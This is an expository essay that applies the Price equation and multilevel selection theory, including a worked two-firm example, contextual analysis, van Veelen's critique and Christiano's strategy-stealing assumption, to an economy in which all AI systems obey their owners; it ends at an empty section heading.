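# The Price equation and the unit of selection among owners and firms that use obedient AI

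## What is selected when AI obeys its owners, and how the Price equation helps

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average value of a trait changes in a population. It splits the change into two parts, one from some members growing faster than others and one from changes in the members themselves. George Price first used it to track gene frequencies, but it also works for a population of firms, where the trait can be the share of revenue that each firm pays in wages.

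Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether the unit of selection, the entity that selection acts on, is the gene, the organism or the group. A similar question comes up in an economy that runs on AI. Suppose every AI system is obedient, meaning that it does what its owner intends and has no aims of its own that conflict with the owner's. The owner is the person or body whose wishes the system carries out. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns disobedient systems. Assuming obedience sets that worry aside and leaves the question of whether competition still changes which aims control resources and, if so, through what entity.

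Owners want different things, and some of those things cost more than others. One owner might reinvest everything its AI earns, while another gives a large part to hospitals. If AI serves both equally well and the gifts bring in no business, the first owner's share of total resources rises, and in time the economy's resources mostly serve aims like the first owner's. This happens even though every AI obeys its owner, so obedience alone does not keep the distribution of aims from changing. How far it changes depends on whether costly aims slow growth and whether owners stick to their aims, which are both empirical questions.

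A generous owner's share of total wealth can shrink even as the owner gets richer. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) points out that the logic of natural selection does not require a struggle over limited resources, though biologists have often made one part of the definition. Lineages that all grow exponentially still undergo selection, provided they grow at different rates. Similarly, a philanthropist's fortune could double every decade and still dwindle to a negligible fraction of total wealth if other fortunes kept growing faster.

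"Aims like the first owner's" leaves open what exactly is doing the growing. There are at least six candidates:

- An owner. A retired engineer has AI agents manage a portfolio and forbids them to buy shares in arms makers.
- A firm. A delivery company replaces its dispatchers with AI, cuts its prices and takes customers from a rival that kept its dispatchers.
- A coalition. Several AI developers agree to test every model for three months before release, and together they gain or lose ground against developers outside the agreement.
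- A nation. One state lets companies build data centres without review, and its economy outgrows that of a stricter neighbour.
- A strategy, meaning a policy for using resources that one owner or firm can copy from another. "Put all profit into computing power" can spread through an industry even if no firm in it outgrows the rest.
- An AI configuration, meaning a particular model together with its prompt, tools and settings. Thousands of offices install the same hard-bargaining purchasing agent, although their owners want quite different things.

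The candidates for the unit of selection overlap. The delivery company belongs to owners, operates in a nation, follows strategies and runs AI configurations, so the same rise in its revenue can count as a success for any of them. To work out which is being selected, we need to state what selection requires and how to account for the changes.

### What selection requires

The usual statement of Darwin's argument comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced it in *The Units of Selection* (1970) to a "logical skeleton" of three principles: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction; and there is a correlation between parents and offspring. Lewontin thought the skeleton applied at every level of biological organisation, hence the plural "Units" in the title. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural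 Selection* quotes a 1985 version, in which he called variation, heredity and differential fitness jointly necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. The chapter recommends reading this as a conditional: "if these three things hold of a trait, expect it to evolve". Darwin's own summary generalised about actual species, but a conditional of this kind can also apply to firms and fortunes.

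The trait here is the share of resources an owner spends on human welfare. Variation means that owners spend different shares, and differential success means that these shares correlate with growth rates. Owners usually have no offspring in the relevant sense, so for a person or firm that lasts, inheritance is mostly persistence. The owner keeps roughly the same aims from year to year, or heirs and successor managers keep to them.

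Any of the three can fail. A law that made every owner spend the same share would remove the variation. If generosity attracted enough customers to pay for itself, the difference in growth would vanish. Inheritance would fail if people who grew rich by thrift reliably became philanthropists in old age, and thrifty owners could then outgrow everyone else for a century without producing a thrifty economy. The six candidates probably differ most in inheritance. A firm may drop a policy when a new chief executive arrives, while a configuration is a set of files that can be copied exactly and stays the same until somebody edits it.

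### Replicators and interactors

Part of biology's long argument over the unit of selection was about words. Richard Dawkins had argued that the debate should be about replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and that organisms are merely the "vehicles" that carry them. The philosopher David Hull replied in 1980 that Dawkins had used one term for two roles, since his replicators both produce copies and influence their own survival (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*). Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and introduced "interactor" for the second. An interactor interacts with its environment as a whole, and how well it does determines which replicators leave copies. A deer is an interactor, and its genes are replicators.

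Robert Brandon then proposed in 1982 to give the two questions separate names. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wanted to use "levels of selection" for the dispute about interactors and "units of selection" for the dispute about replicators. The proposal did not settle usage, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the unit of selection. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, use "unit" in the opposite way and hold that interactors, not replicators, are the causal unit of selection.

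Owners, firms, coalitions and nations are usually interactors, while strategies and AI configurations are replicators. Suppose two freight companies differ only in the AI configuration that plans their routes. The company with the better planner grows faster. Here the company is the interactor and the planner is the replicator. If the slower company then installs the better planner too, the two companies grow at the same rate and selection between them stops, even though the planner has just spread from part of the market to all of it.

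By assumption, the obedient AI planner in this example has no conflicting aims of its own to spread. Its success therefore changes which aims control resources only if it serves some aims better than others or reaches some owners sooner. This differs from a gene for thick fur, which carries its trait wherever it goes.

### Fitness without offspring

In biology, fitness usually means the number of offspring. That measure doesn't work for a company that grows without producing any. Price recognized this problem by about 1971, when he wrote *The Nature of Selection*, which was published after his death (Price, 1995). The paper presents a concept of selection broad enough to cover chemistry, language and markets, and its examples include the rise and fall of firms and products.

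Price modeled selection with a row of flasks, each holding some amount of a solution at some concentration. Someone pours a little from one flask, a lot from another and perhaps nothing from a third into a matching row of beakers. If they pour a larger proportion of the strong solutions than of the weak ones, the average concentration is higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. The model compares only paired amounts before and after, so it doesn't require parents or offspring. Price allowed the amount in a beaker to exceed the amount in its flask, since populations can grow, and he allowed the concentration to change during the transfer. Selection has occurred when the amounts transferred are non-randomly related to the property of interest. This definition covers both blind forces and intelligent agents with preferences, so it suits markets, where customers and investors choose on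 purpose.

The same idea appears in Price (1970), the *Nature* paper that introduced the equation. If a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ, the mathematics gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it, even though nobody reproduces. Biologists make a related adjustment for organisms that survive from one count to the next. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, for example, counts a surviving individual among its own offspring.

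For an owner or a firm, fitness is the factor by which its resources grow over the period. A company that ends the year with a tenth more resources has a fitness of 1.1, and one that goes bankrupt and is left with nothing has a fitness of zero. When companies merge, each predecessor gets credit for a fraction of the merged company, in line with the partial assignments that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, allows for descendants with more than one ancestor. The basic equation doesn't cover a company founded from nothing, because it has no predecessor, but LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that adds a third term for descendants without ancestors.

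### Deriving the equation

Number the owners $i = 1, 2, \dots, n$. Let $R_i$ be the resources of owner $i$ at the start of the period and $R_i'$ the resources at the end. Three quantities follow. The owner's starting share of all resources is $q_i = R_i / \sum_k R_k$. Its fitness is $w_i = R_i'/R_i$. Average fitness is $\bar w = \sum_i q_i w_i$, and because each owner counts in proportion to its share, $\bar w$ is also the growth factor of everybody's resources taken together. An owner's share at the end is its old share, scaled up or down according to whether it beat the average:

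$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Let $z_i$ be the owner's trait at the start, $z_i'$ the trait at the end, and $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$. The average trait is $\bar z = \sum_i q_i z_i$. If $z_i$ is the fraction of its resources that owner $i$ spends on human welfare, then $\bar z$ is the fraction that the whole population of owners spends. The aim is an expression for the change in it:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

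Replace $z_i'$ with $z_i + \Delta z_i$ and collect terms:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

This is already the Price equation in its plainest form. In the first sum the traits stay fixed and the shares move. In the second the shares stay at their final values and the traits move. What remains is to rewrite both sums in terms of fitness. For the first, the formula for $q_i'$ gives

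$$\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w} - 1\right) z_i = \frac{1}{\bar w}\left(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \bar w\,\bar z\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

because the average of a product minus the product of the averages is the definition of a covariance. The second sum becomes

$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i = \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where E stands for the average over owners, again in proportion to their starting shares. Put together:

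$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. Many papers, including Gardner's, measure fitness relative to the average, so $\bar w$ equals one and drops out.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. To calculate it, we subtract the average growth from each owner's growth and the average trait from its trait, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all owners. The product is positive for an owner who is above average on both or below average on both, and negative for one who is above on one and below on the other. If owners who spend more on welfare tend to grow more slowly, the covariance is negative, and the selection term lowers average welfare spending.

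A covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. This product reflects two of Lewontin's conditions, since the selection term is zero if owners do not vary in the trait or if the line is flat. The product gives the selection term exactly even when the line fits the individual points badly. Gardner calls it a mistake to infer from the straight line, as some readers have, that the equation assumes a simple proportional effect of trait on growth.

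Lewontin's remaining condition, inheritance, depends on the transmission term. If owners keep their traits, $\Delta z_i$ is zero for everyone and selection accounts for all of the change. If they do not, the term can add to the effect of selection, cancel it or outweigh it. Frank stresses that the term includes everything the selection term leaves out, even lightning strikes. It therefore covers owners changing their minds, heirs disagreeing with founders, a firm copying a competitor's policy, and a new tax that makes every owner cut its welfare spending.

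Learning can enter either term of the Price equation, depending on whether the unit passes it on. Frank (2025) draws this distinction in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Suppose a firm retunes its AI agents throughout the year. If it starts the next year with the retuned agents, the tuning is a change in the trait and enters through $\Delta z$. If it returns to the original settings every January, the retuning affects only how fast the firm grew. Selection then acts on the original settings, including how good a starting point they make for a year of tuning.

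To use the equation, an analyst must specify four things, which Gardner calls the unit of selection (what the index $i$ counts), the arena (the whole set of units being compared), the character ($z$) and the target ($w$). If the units are owners, the arena might be all investors in one country, the character the share each spends on welfare, and the target the growth of each fortune. If the units are configurations, the arena might be every purchasing agent now running, and the target the growth in the number of copies. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the analyst has to choose between them, and the choice determines which events count as selection. For instance, when one owner copies another's strategy, the copying belongs to the transmission term if the units are owners and to the selection term if the units are strategies.

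### Groups inside the population

Owners live in nations, and divisions belong to firms. To see what happens at both levels, sort the owners into groups and number the groups $g$. Let $w_g$ be the growth factor of a group's combined resources and $z_g$ the average trait of its members, each in proportion to resources. Nothing in the derivation required the units to be single owners, so it holds for groups as well. Multiplied through by $\bar w$, it reads

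$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_g, z_g) + \mathrm{E}(w_g\,\Delta z_g)$$

Look at the last term. Inside the average stands $w_g\,\Delta z_g$, a group's growth factor times the change in its average trait. That is exactly what stands on the left of the equation, only for one group in place of the whole population. A group is a population of members, so the equation applies to it too:

$$w_g\,\Delta z_g = \mathrm{Cov}_g(w,z) + \mathrm{E}_g(w\,\Delta z)$$

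Here the subscript on Cov and E means that they run over the members of group $g$ alone. Substituting this into the line before gives the two-level form:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_g, z_g) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,z)\big] + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is between-group selection, the second is within-group selection averaged across the groups, and the third is transmission among the members. Repeating the step separates as many levels as needed, such as divisions within firms within nations.

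The two selection terms can have opposite signs. Within every nation, owners who spend heavily on welfare might grow more slowly than those who spend less, making the within-group term negative. Nations with many such owners might still outgrow the others, perhaps because their workers are healthier, making the between-group term positive. Gardner finds no general reason to expect either term to dominate, although some mid-twentieth-century biologists assumed that the good of the group must win. Which term dominates depends on how much groups differ from one another compared with how much members differ within them, and on how strongly the trait is associated with growth at each level.

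The substitution can also reveal selection inside a firm. In a comparison between companies, a change in one company's average trait during the year belongs to the transmission term. But part of that change may be selection among the company's divisions, with the aggressive ones taking budget from the rest.

Frank notes that the groups in the Price equation need no spatial or biological meaning. Sorting owners by the first letter of their surname would still give a correct between-group term. A nonzero between-group term is therefore weak evidence that groups compete as wholes.

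### Where the equation came from

According to LaGatta, Alan Robertson independently found the covariance formula for selection in 1966, before Price, in work on dairy farming. Price derived it for gene frequencies in 1970, along with an extra term for changes in transmission, and expressed surprise that so simple a relation had gone unrecognised. His paper mentioned group selection only as a case that would need more mathematics. He supplied that in a second paper in 1972, which extended the method to nested levels.

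The biologist W. D. Hamilton, known for explaining altruism through kinship, made the most use of the Price equation. At the time, he thought group selection was too vague an idea for a working evolutionist to bother with. ProSocial World (2022) reprints his memory of Price asking whether he had seen how the formula worked for groups, which he had not. Hamilton later changed his mind about group selection. Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man* recounts that his 1975 paper of that name used the equation to separate levels of selection in human evolution. Frank traces essentially all modern discussion of multilevel selection to Price's 1972 paper and Hamilton's development of it.

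### An identity

The derivation uses only definitions and rearrangement and assumes nothing about how owners behave, so the equation holds for any numbers and no observation could count against it. Critics have therefore called it a tautology, a word Frank had already used for it approvingly. Price wrote in 1970 that seeing selection as a covariance gives no advantage in numerical calculation but much advantage in reasoning and building models.

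One can use the Price equation in two ways. One can assume growth rates and changes in traits and calculate what the population will look like at the end of a period. Or one can start with records from the beginning and end of the period, as economists do with data on firms, and calculate how much of the change was due to selection. The forward calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions, and it covers a single period. Calculating the next period requires new growth rates, which the equation does not supply. If thrifty owners outgrew generous ones last year because interest rates were high, the selection term for last year is correct but may be useless for predicting this year's selection.

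The backward calculation measures selection but doesn't explain it. Some of the covariance may be luck, as when a few thrifty owners happen to hold the right shares. Gardner describes a version that removes chance in principle by replacing each unit's actual fitness with its expected fitness across all possible outcomes, but calculating that expectation requires a model of how growth happens. Thrift may also covary with growth only because it is correlated with another trait that causes growth. Price gave the example of a prospector who picks ore samples by their visible gold. If silver occurs alongside gold in that ore, the chosen samples will also be rich in silver, although the prospector never looked for it. Similarly, suppose the owners who spend little on welfare also bought AI chips early, and the chips made them grow. The selection term for thrift would be large in every year's accounts,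 but it would disappear once the generous owners had chips too.

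## One population of owners counted in different ways

A numerical example of the two-level Price equation needs only eight owners, each starting the year with one unit of capital. They are split between two partnerships of four, firms A and B. The partners in a firm trade under a shared name but keep separate accounts, and each has an obedient AI that deals with that partner's customers. A restrained owner (z = 1) tells the AI never to charge hidden fees. An unrestrained owner (z = 0) tells it to charge them wherever the law allows. Three of the owners in firm A are restrained, compared with one in firm B.

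Hidden fees earn money for the owner who charges them, but they drive customers away from everyone who trades under the same name. Suppose an owner's growth factor over the year is

$$w = 1 + 0.8\,Z - 0.2\,z$$

where $Z$ is the average restraint in the owner's firm. Restraint then costs an owner 0.2, and a firm made up entirely of restrained owners adds 0.8 to the growth of every member.

| Owners | Number | Growth factor | Capital at the end |
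|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, restrained | 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Firm A, unrestrained | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Firm B, restrained | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Firm B, unrestrained | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Restrained owners' share of capital falls inside both firms, from 0.75 to 0.724 in firm A and from 0.25 to 0.217 in firm B. In the whole population, though, their share stays at one half, with 5.2 of the 10.4 units at the end. This is because firm A, where restrained owners hold most of the capital, grows by 45%, while firm B grows by only 15%. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend that appears in every group vanishes or reverses in the pooled data.

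The two-level equation splits this lack of change into a between-firm term and a within-firm term. Average growth is 1.3 and average restraint is 0.5. Firm A is 0.15 above average in growth and 0.25 above in restraint, and firm B is equally far below on both. The product of the two deviations is 0.0375 for each firm, so the between-firm term is +0.0375. Inside each firm, the covariance of growth and restraint is −0.0375, so the two terms cancel. The transmission term is zero because nobody changed policy.

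If a good name is worth 1.0 instead of 0.8, the between-firm term rises to +0.05 and the within-firm term doesn't change. Restrained owners then finish with 5.7 units out of 11.2, and average restraint rises to 0.509.

### The threshold

The same reasoning works for any benefit and cost. Write $b$ for the benefit of a fully restrained firm (0.8 above) and $c$ for the owner's cost (0.2). A firm's average growth is $1 + (b-c)Z$, because its members bear the cost in proportion to how many of them are restrained. The slope of growth on restraint is therefore $b-c$ between firms and $-c$ inside them. A covariance is a slope times a variance, so if $V_B$ is the variance of the firm averages and $V_W$ the average variance inside firms,

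$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = (b-c)\,V_B - c\,V_W$$

Restraint gains when the right-hand side is positive. Let $F = V_B/(V_B+V_W)$, the between-group share of the variance in the trait. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{b-c}{c} > \frac{1-F}{F}$$

Here $V_B$ is 0.0625 and $V_W$ is 0.1875, so $F$ is 0.25 and the between-group slope must be more than three times the within-group cost. When $b$ is 0.8, the slope is exactly three times the cost, which explains the standstill. When $b$ is 1.0, the slope is four times the cost.

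The condition simplifies to $bF > c$, which has the form of Hamilton's rule. That rule, from the theory of kin selection, holds that altruism evolves if the benefit to the recipient, times the relatedness between the two parties, exceeds the cost to the giver. $F$ takes the place of relatedness. Gardner concludes from this kind of equivalence that biologists' long dispute over kin selection and group selection was largely about nothing, since both theories divide up one and the same covariance. Few of his colleagues go quite that far. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group selection models and found 68 that discussed the equivalence. Twelve accepted it without qualification and three rejected it, while the rest accepted it only in some cases or denied that it settles what explains the outcome. (One author did all the coding, so the counts are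 approximate.)

$F$ depends on how owners are grouped into firms. The review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that when similar individuals group together, there is less variation within groups for selection to act on and more between them. If all four restrained owners shared one firm, $F$ would be 1, and any benefit larger than the cost would be enough. If chance alone assigned a very large population to firms of $n$ owners, $F$ would average $1/n$. For firms of a hundred owners that is 0.01, and the slope between firms would have to be 99 times the cost. Large groups therefore need some process that sorts owners by policy or makes members of a group alike. Measurements of $F$ for human groups appear later, in the discussion of nations.

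Suppose a restrained owner in firm A starts charging hidden fees. This raises the owner's growth factor by 0.2, but it also reduces the firm's average restraint from 0.75 to 0.5, which lowers every member's growth factor by 0.2. The switcher's growth factor therefore stays at 1.4, while the three colleagues each lose 0.2. Restraint "loses" inside the firm only in the sense that restrained owners grow more slowly than their unrestrained partners. The within-group term measures this relative growth, not the incentive to switch. An owner who wanted as much capital as possible, and did not care about outgrowing the partners, would have no reason to switch.

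Price came to find his equation less useful than he had hoped. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to Hamilton in August 1973 that it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. In the threshold formula, for example, a slope of 0.6 and a variance of 0.0625 give a between-firm term of +0.0375, but half the slope and twice the variance would give the same figure. Anyone who wants to know whether a policy of restraint will do well in another industry needs the slope and the variance separately.

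The threshold also applies to only one period. If the eight owners keep the original growth rule and nobody switches or moves, average restraint stays close to 0.5 for about four years and then falls, reaching 0.38 by the tenth. Firm A still outgrows firm B, but unrestrained owners hold a growing share of firm A's capital. Because both firms contain an unrestrained owner, average restraint must eventually fall to zero, and raising $b$ to 1.0 only delays this.

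Larger populations can avoid that outcome. Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, model infinitely many groups of infinite size. Defectors outgrow cooperators inside each group, while whole groups copy themselves and replace others at a rate that depends on how cooperative they are. Cooperation survives indefinitely if competition between groups is stronger than a certain threshold; otherwise defectors take over entirely. The threshold depends partly on how the starting population is distributed among groups that are almost wholly cooperative, since only those can keep replenishing the supply of cooperators. However strong the competition between groups, their long-run average performance in the model cannot exceed that of a group of pure cooperators, even if a mixed group would do better.

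### Switching policies and regrouping the owners

Under the original rule, average restraint did not change. If a tenth of the restrained owners' final capital then switches to hidden fees, restrained capital falls from 5.2 units to 4.68, and average restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The selection terms still cancel, so the transmission term accounts for the whole fall, even if the owners switched because they had watched an unrestrained partner grow faster.

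Without the switching, the same eight owners can also be sorted by AI configuration instead of by firm. All four restrained owners use one configuration, which refuses hidden fees, and the other four use one that charges them. The owners using each configuration start with a total of four units of capital and end with 5.2. The between-group term is zero because the two groups grew equally, and the within-group term is zero because everyone who uses a given configuration has the same trait. Sorting by firm gave two terms of 0.0375 with opposite signs, although each owner's growth is the same under both sortings.

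The contrast is more misleading when $b$ is 1.0. Sorting by firm splits the net gain in restraint of +0.0125 into +0.05 between firms and −0.0375 within them. The restrained configuration grew by a factor of 1.55 in firm A and 1.05 in firm B, and it did well on average because most of its users had restrained partners. Sorting by configuration puts the entire gain between groups, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the market is selecting the restrained configuration.

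Even after owners have been sorted into groups, there is more than one way to measure a group's success. Suppose firm A stays whole while firm B breaks up into four one-owner firms. Firm A has done better if we count capital, but firm B has if we count firms. Biologists have the same difficulty with groups that bud off new groups. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, discusses Okasha's example of two groups that each leave twelve offspring, one in four groups of three and the other in three groups of four. He measures a group's success by its expected long-term genetic contribution, which is the same whether it is summed over individuals or over groups. The nearest equivalent for firms is a long-run share of resources. By that standard, capital is the better measure here, unless small firms have better prospects than large ones.

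### Contextual analysis

Biologists who distrust the between-group term have an alternative. In 1987 Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth borrowed a regression method from the social sciences, contextual analysis, which Charles Goodnight and others went on to apply to selection at several levels. It treats the average of a group as a property of each member. An owner in firm A has a restraint of its own, 0 or 1, and also has the property of belonging to a firm whose average is 0.75. The method then regresses growth on both properties at once:

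$$w = \alpha + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 Z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. $\beta_1$ is the effect of an owner's own restraint with the firm average held fixed, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of the firm average with the owner's own restraint held fixed. The change due to selection becomes $\beta_1\mathrm{Var}(z) + \beta_2\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. For the eight owners, $\beta_1$ is −0.2 and $\beta_2$ is 0.8, so the individual part is −0.05 and the group part is +0.05. The total is zero, as before, but both parts are larger in magnitude than in the Price version.

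The case for contextual analysis is clearest when the group has no effect on how well its members do. In *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha (2004) discusses an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober in which taller organisms survive better whatever group they are in. Groups of tall organisms then do better than groups of short ones, and the Price method counts this as group selection, although every individual would have done equally well in another group. The same happens to the owners if hidden fees stop affecting the firm's name, so that $b$ is zero. Firm A grows more slowly only because it has more owners who forgo the fees, yet the between-firm term is −0.0125. Contextual analysis puts the group part at zero. In his book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha calls such effects cross-level by-products.

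The problem with contextual analysis is that it can report a group part even when neither firm gains on the other. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.2, the two firms grow equally, as they might if a regulator capped the growth of each. Inside them, an owner still does better among restrained partners. A restrained owner's growth factor, for example, is 0.95 in firm A and 0.85 in firm B. Contextual analysis therefore reports a group part of +0.0125. Okasha (2004) compared three techniques in a second paper from the same year, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, and found none wholly satisfactory. One detects group selection where individual traits alone determine fitness, and the other two detect it where groups do not differ in fitness.

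| Benefit of a restrained firm ($b$) | Price: between firms | Price: within firms | Contextual: firm average | Contextual: own trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.0375 | −0.0375 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.05 | −0.0375 | +0.0625 | −0.05 | +0.0125 |
| 0 | −0.0125 | −0.0375 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.0375 | +0.0125 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |

Okasha prefers the contextual method on balance. Gardner objects that it explains only the fitness of individuals, so it does not measure group selection in any traditional sense. The Price term measures whether restrained firms gained on others, while the contextual term measures whether an owner's growth depended on its partners.

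Field biologists often want the second of these. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* regresses each male's fitness on his own aggression and on the average aggression of the males around him. It rejects the Price method because that method can count a by-product as group selection. The results depend on choices about scale. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which covers 19 years of data, measures individual traits relative to the animal's own group in that year, but group traits relative to all groups in all years. An analyst of firms would also have to decide whether to measure an owner's restraint relative to its partners or to the whole industry.

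### Does the equation explain anything?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen raises a more basic objection in *The problem with the price equation* (2020). He argues that because the equation holds whatever the relation between trait and fitness, its regression coefficients need not describe that relation. He thinks the failure to notice this has damaged the study of group selection. He and his colleagues had earlier compared the equation to a footballer saying that his team will win its next match by scoring more goals than the other side.

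*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports a simulation with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1. Expected offspring rose with the square of the trait, with no linear effect, yet the Price equation in its usual regression form gave a linear slope of 0.984. The equation balanced, but its slope did not estimate anything in the process that produced the data. Van Veelen's remedy is a generalized version that yields a different Price-like equation for every statistical model of fitness. All of these equations are exact for all data. *The Generalized Price Equation* proposes choosing among them as statisticians choose among models, by testing which fits. A coefficient that changes when the make-up of the population changes is a warning sign of a wrong choice.

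The original data on the eight owners cannot show whether a firm's good name grows steadily with restraint. Suppose instead that customers check whether at least three of the four partners are restrained, and if so, every partner's growth factor rises by 0.4 from a base of 1.2. Subtracting the same private cost of 0.2 for each restrained owner gives the same eight growth factors as in the table, and therefore the same Price and contextual terms. But if a restrained owner from firm A and an unrestrained one from firm B trade places, leaving two of each in both firms, the steady rule gives growth factors of 1.2 for restrained owners and 1.4 for unrestrained ones, while the three-out-of-four rule gives 1.0 and 1.2. Because the rules give identical results for the two firms at their present make-up, telling them apart would require data on firms with other mixtures of owners.

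Gardner accepts the football comparison but uses it to defend the equation, since a child learning the game does need to be told that the aim is to score more goals than the other team. He thinks the equation's purpose is to define selection for every case, which a model with specific assumptions cannot do, and that the model's purpose is to make predictions. The commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* welcomes van Veelen's framework for its more meaningful parameters, but notes that it too takes the outcome of selection as given and does not predict it.

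Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, concedes more in defending the equation. He shows that it is the ordinary rule for splitting the change in a product, and that this rule does not identify causes. Economists use the same algebra to split the wage gap between two groups into two parts. One part is due to differences in, say, education, valued at the first group's rates of pay. The other is due to differences in what the groups are paid for the same education, and may reflect discrimination or some other difference that nobody measured. Frank argues that analysts introduce causes when they interpret the coefficients as effects and decide what to hold fixed in an imagined comparison. He adds that economists have studied for decades how their answers depend on the choice of reference group and predictors, and that the lessons apply to biology.

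Okasha takes a similar position, treating a positive covariance as evidence that a trait raises fitness, though further facts can overturn that evidence. *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* is more critical. It calls the equation a "useful data visualization tool" and describes its division into individual and group selection as questionable terminology.

Van Veelen's criticism is strongest against the threshold $bF > c$, which assumes that $b$ is constant. Under the three-out-of-four rule there is no constant $b$, and a forecast based on one would fail as soon as the firms' membership changed. The figures of +0.0375 and −0.0375 are correct under both rules about customers.

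### Evidence that would identify a level

Martins and Nomura conclude that between-group and within-group terms do not by themselves determine the level at which selection acts, which depends on the process that produces those terms. They also follow the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who separates two further questions from those about interactors and replicators: which entity benefits in the long run, and which entity has adaptations. The answers may differ within a single case. For example, a firm could be the interactor while the AI configuration is copied and an owner benefits.

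Adaptation is the strictest test of whether a group is a unit of selection. Gardner (2015) argues that groups will look designed to maximize their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, as when the members are clones. By that standard firm A is not an adapted unit, however fast it outgrows firm B, because its unrestrained partner is still gaining on the other partners.

The causes of group success can also be hard to separate. Gardner contrasts group selection with a case at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were less likely than men to be admitted to graduate study overall, but not within individual departments. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex. The arithmetic of group selection is similar, but groups of altruists do well because their members are altruists, whereas women's applications did not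 make the departments selective. As in the Berkeley case, Firm A's members might not explain its result, because it might have grown faster thanks to a valuable licence rather than its owners' restraint. With only two firms, the accounts would be exactly the same whether the cause was a licence or a good name.

Sober tests for group selection by asking what would happen to an individual with a given trait if it moved to a different kind of group. For the eight owners, the restrained partner in firm B could trade places with one of the three in firm A, which would leave both firms' averages unchanged. If the newcomer to firm A then grew by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.0, its earlier slow growth was due to firm B and not to the owner's skill or clients. The exchange would not show whether firm A's good name or its licence made the difference, since the newcomer would enjoy both.

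That requires changing one partner's restraint while leaving the firm alone. An experimenter could pick one of firm A's restrained owners at random, have that owner's AI charge hidden fees for a year, and watch the two partners who are still restrained. If the licence explains the firm's success, their growth stays at 1.4. If the firm's reputation improves steadily with restraint, their growth falls to 1.2, and if customers insist on three restrained partners out of four, it falls to 1.0. Ruling out luck would take many firms, but obedient AI makes the treatment unusually easy to apply, because the experimenter only has to change an instruction.

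## Owners: can those with costly values copy the winning strategy?

In the examples so far, owners' values affected how they did business. The restrained owners refused to charge hidden fees and grew more slowly than their partners. But many values concern only what resources are used for. Someone who wants to build hospitals could run a portfolio exactly as a miser would and differ only in what they do with the money at the end. If every owner did this, competition would have no effect on which aims control resources.

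### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed this idea for a different problem. He imagined a world in which AI systems with their own goals hold 1% of resources and humans hold the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. Christiano combines this with a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, in which humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all hundred parties end up with equal influence, so humans keep 99%.

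The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holders can decide later how to use it. Money is the clearest case, since one investor can copy another's trades and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies are harder to copy. For example, preferring to deal with people who share your values works better the more of them there are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round.

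The symmetry argument applies equally when the rival is a person with obedient AI and different tastes. Let $z$ be the share of resources that an owner ultimately wants to devote to human welfare. If all owners grow by the same factor, every $w_i$ equals $\bar w$ and initial shares persist. If owners grow at different rates, through luck or skill, their shares change. Selection still leaves the average of $z$ unchanged if the differences in growth are uncorrelated with owners' values, because $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is then zero.

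Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Exceptions that obedience leaves in place

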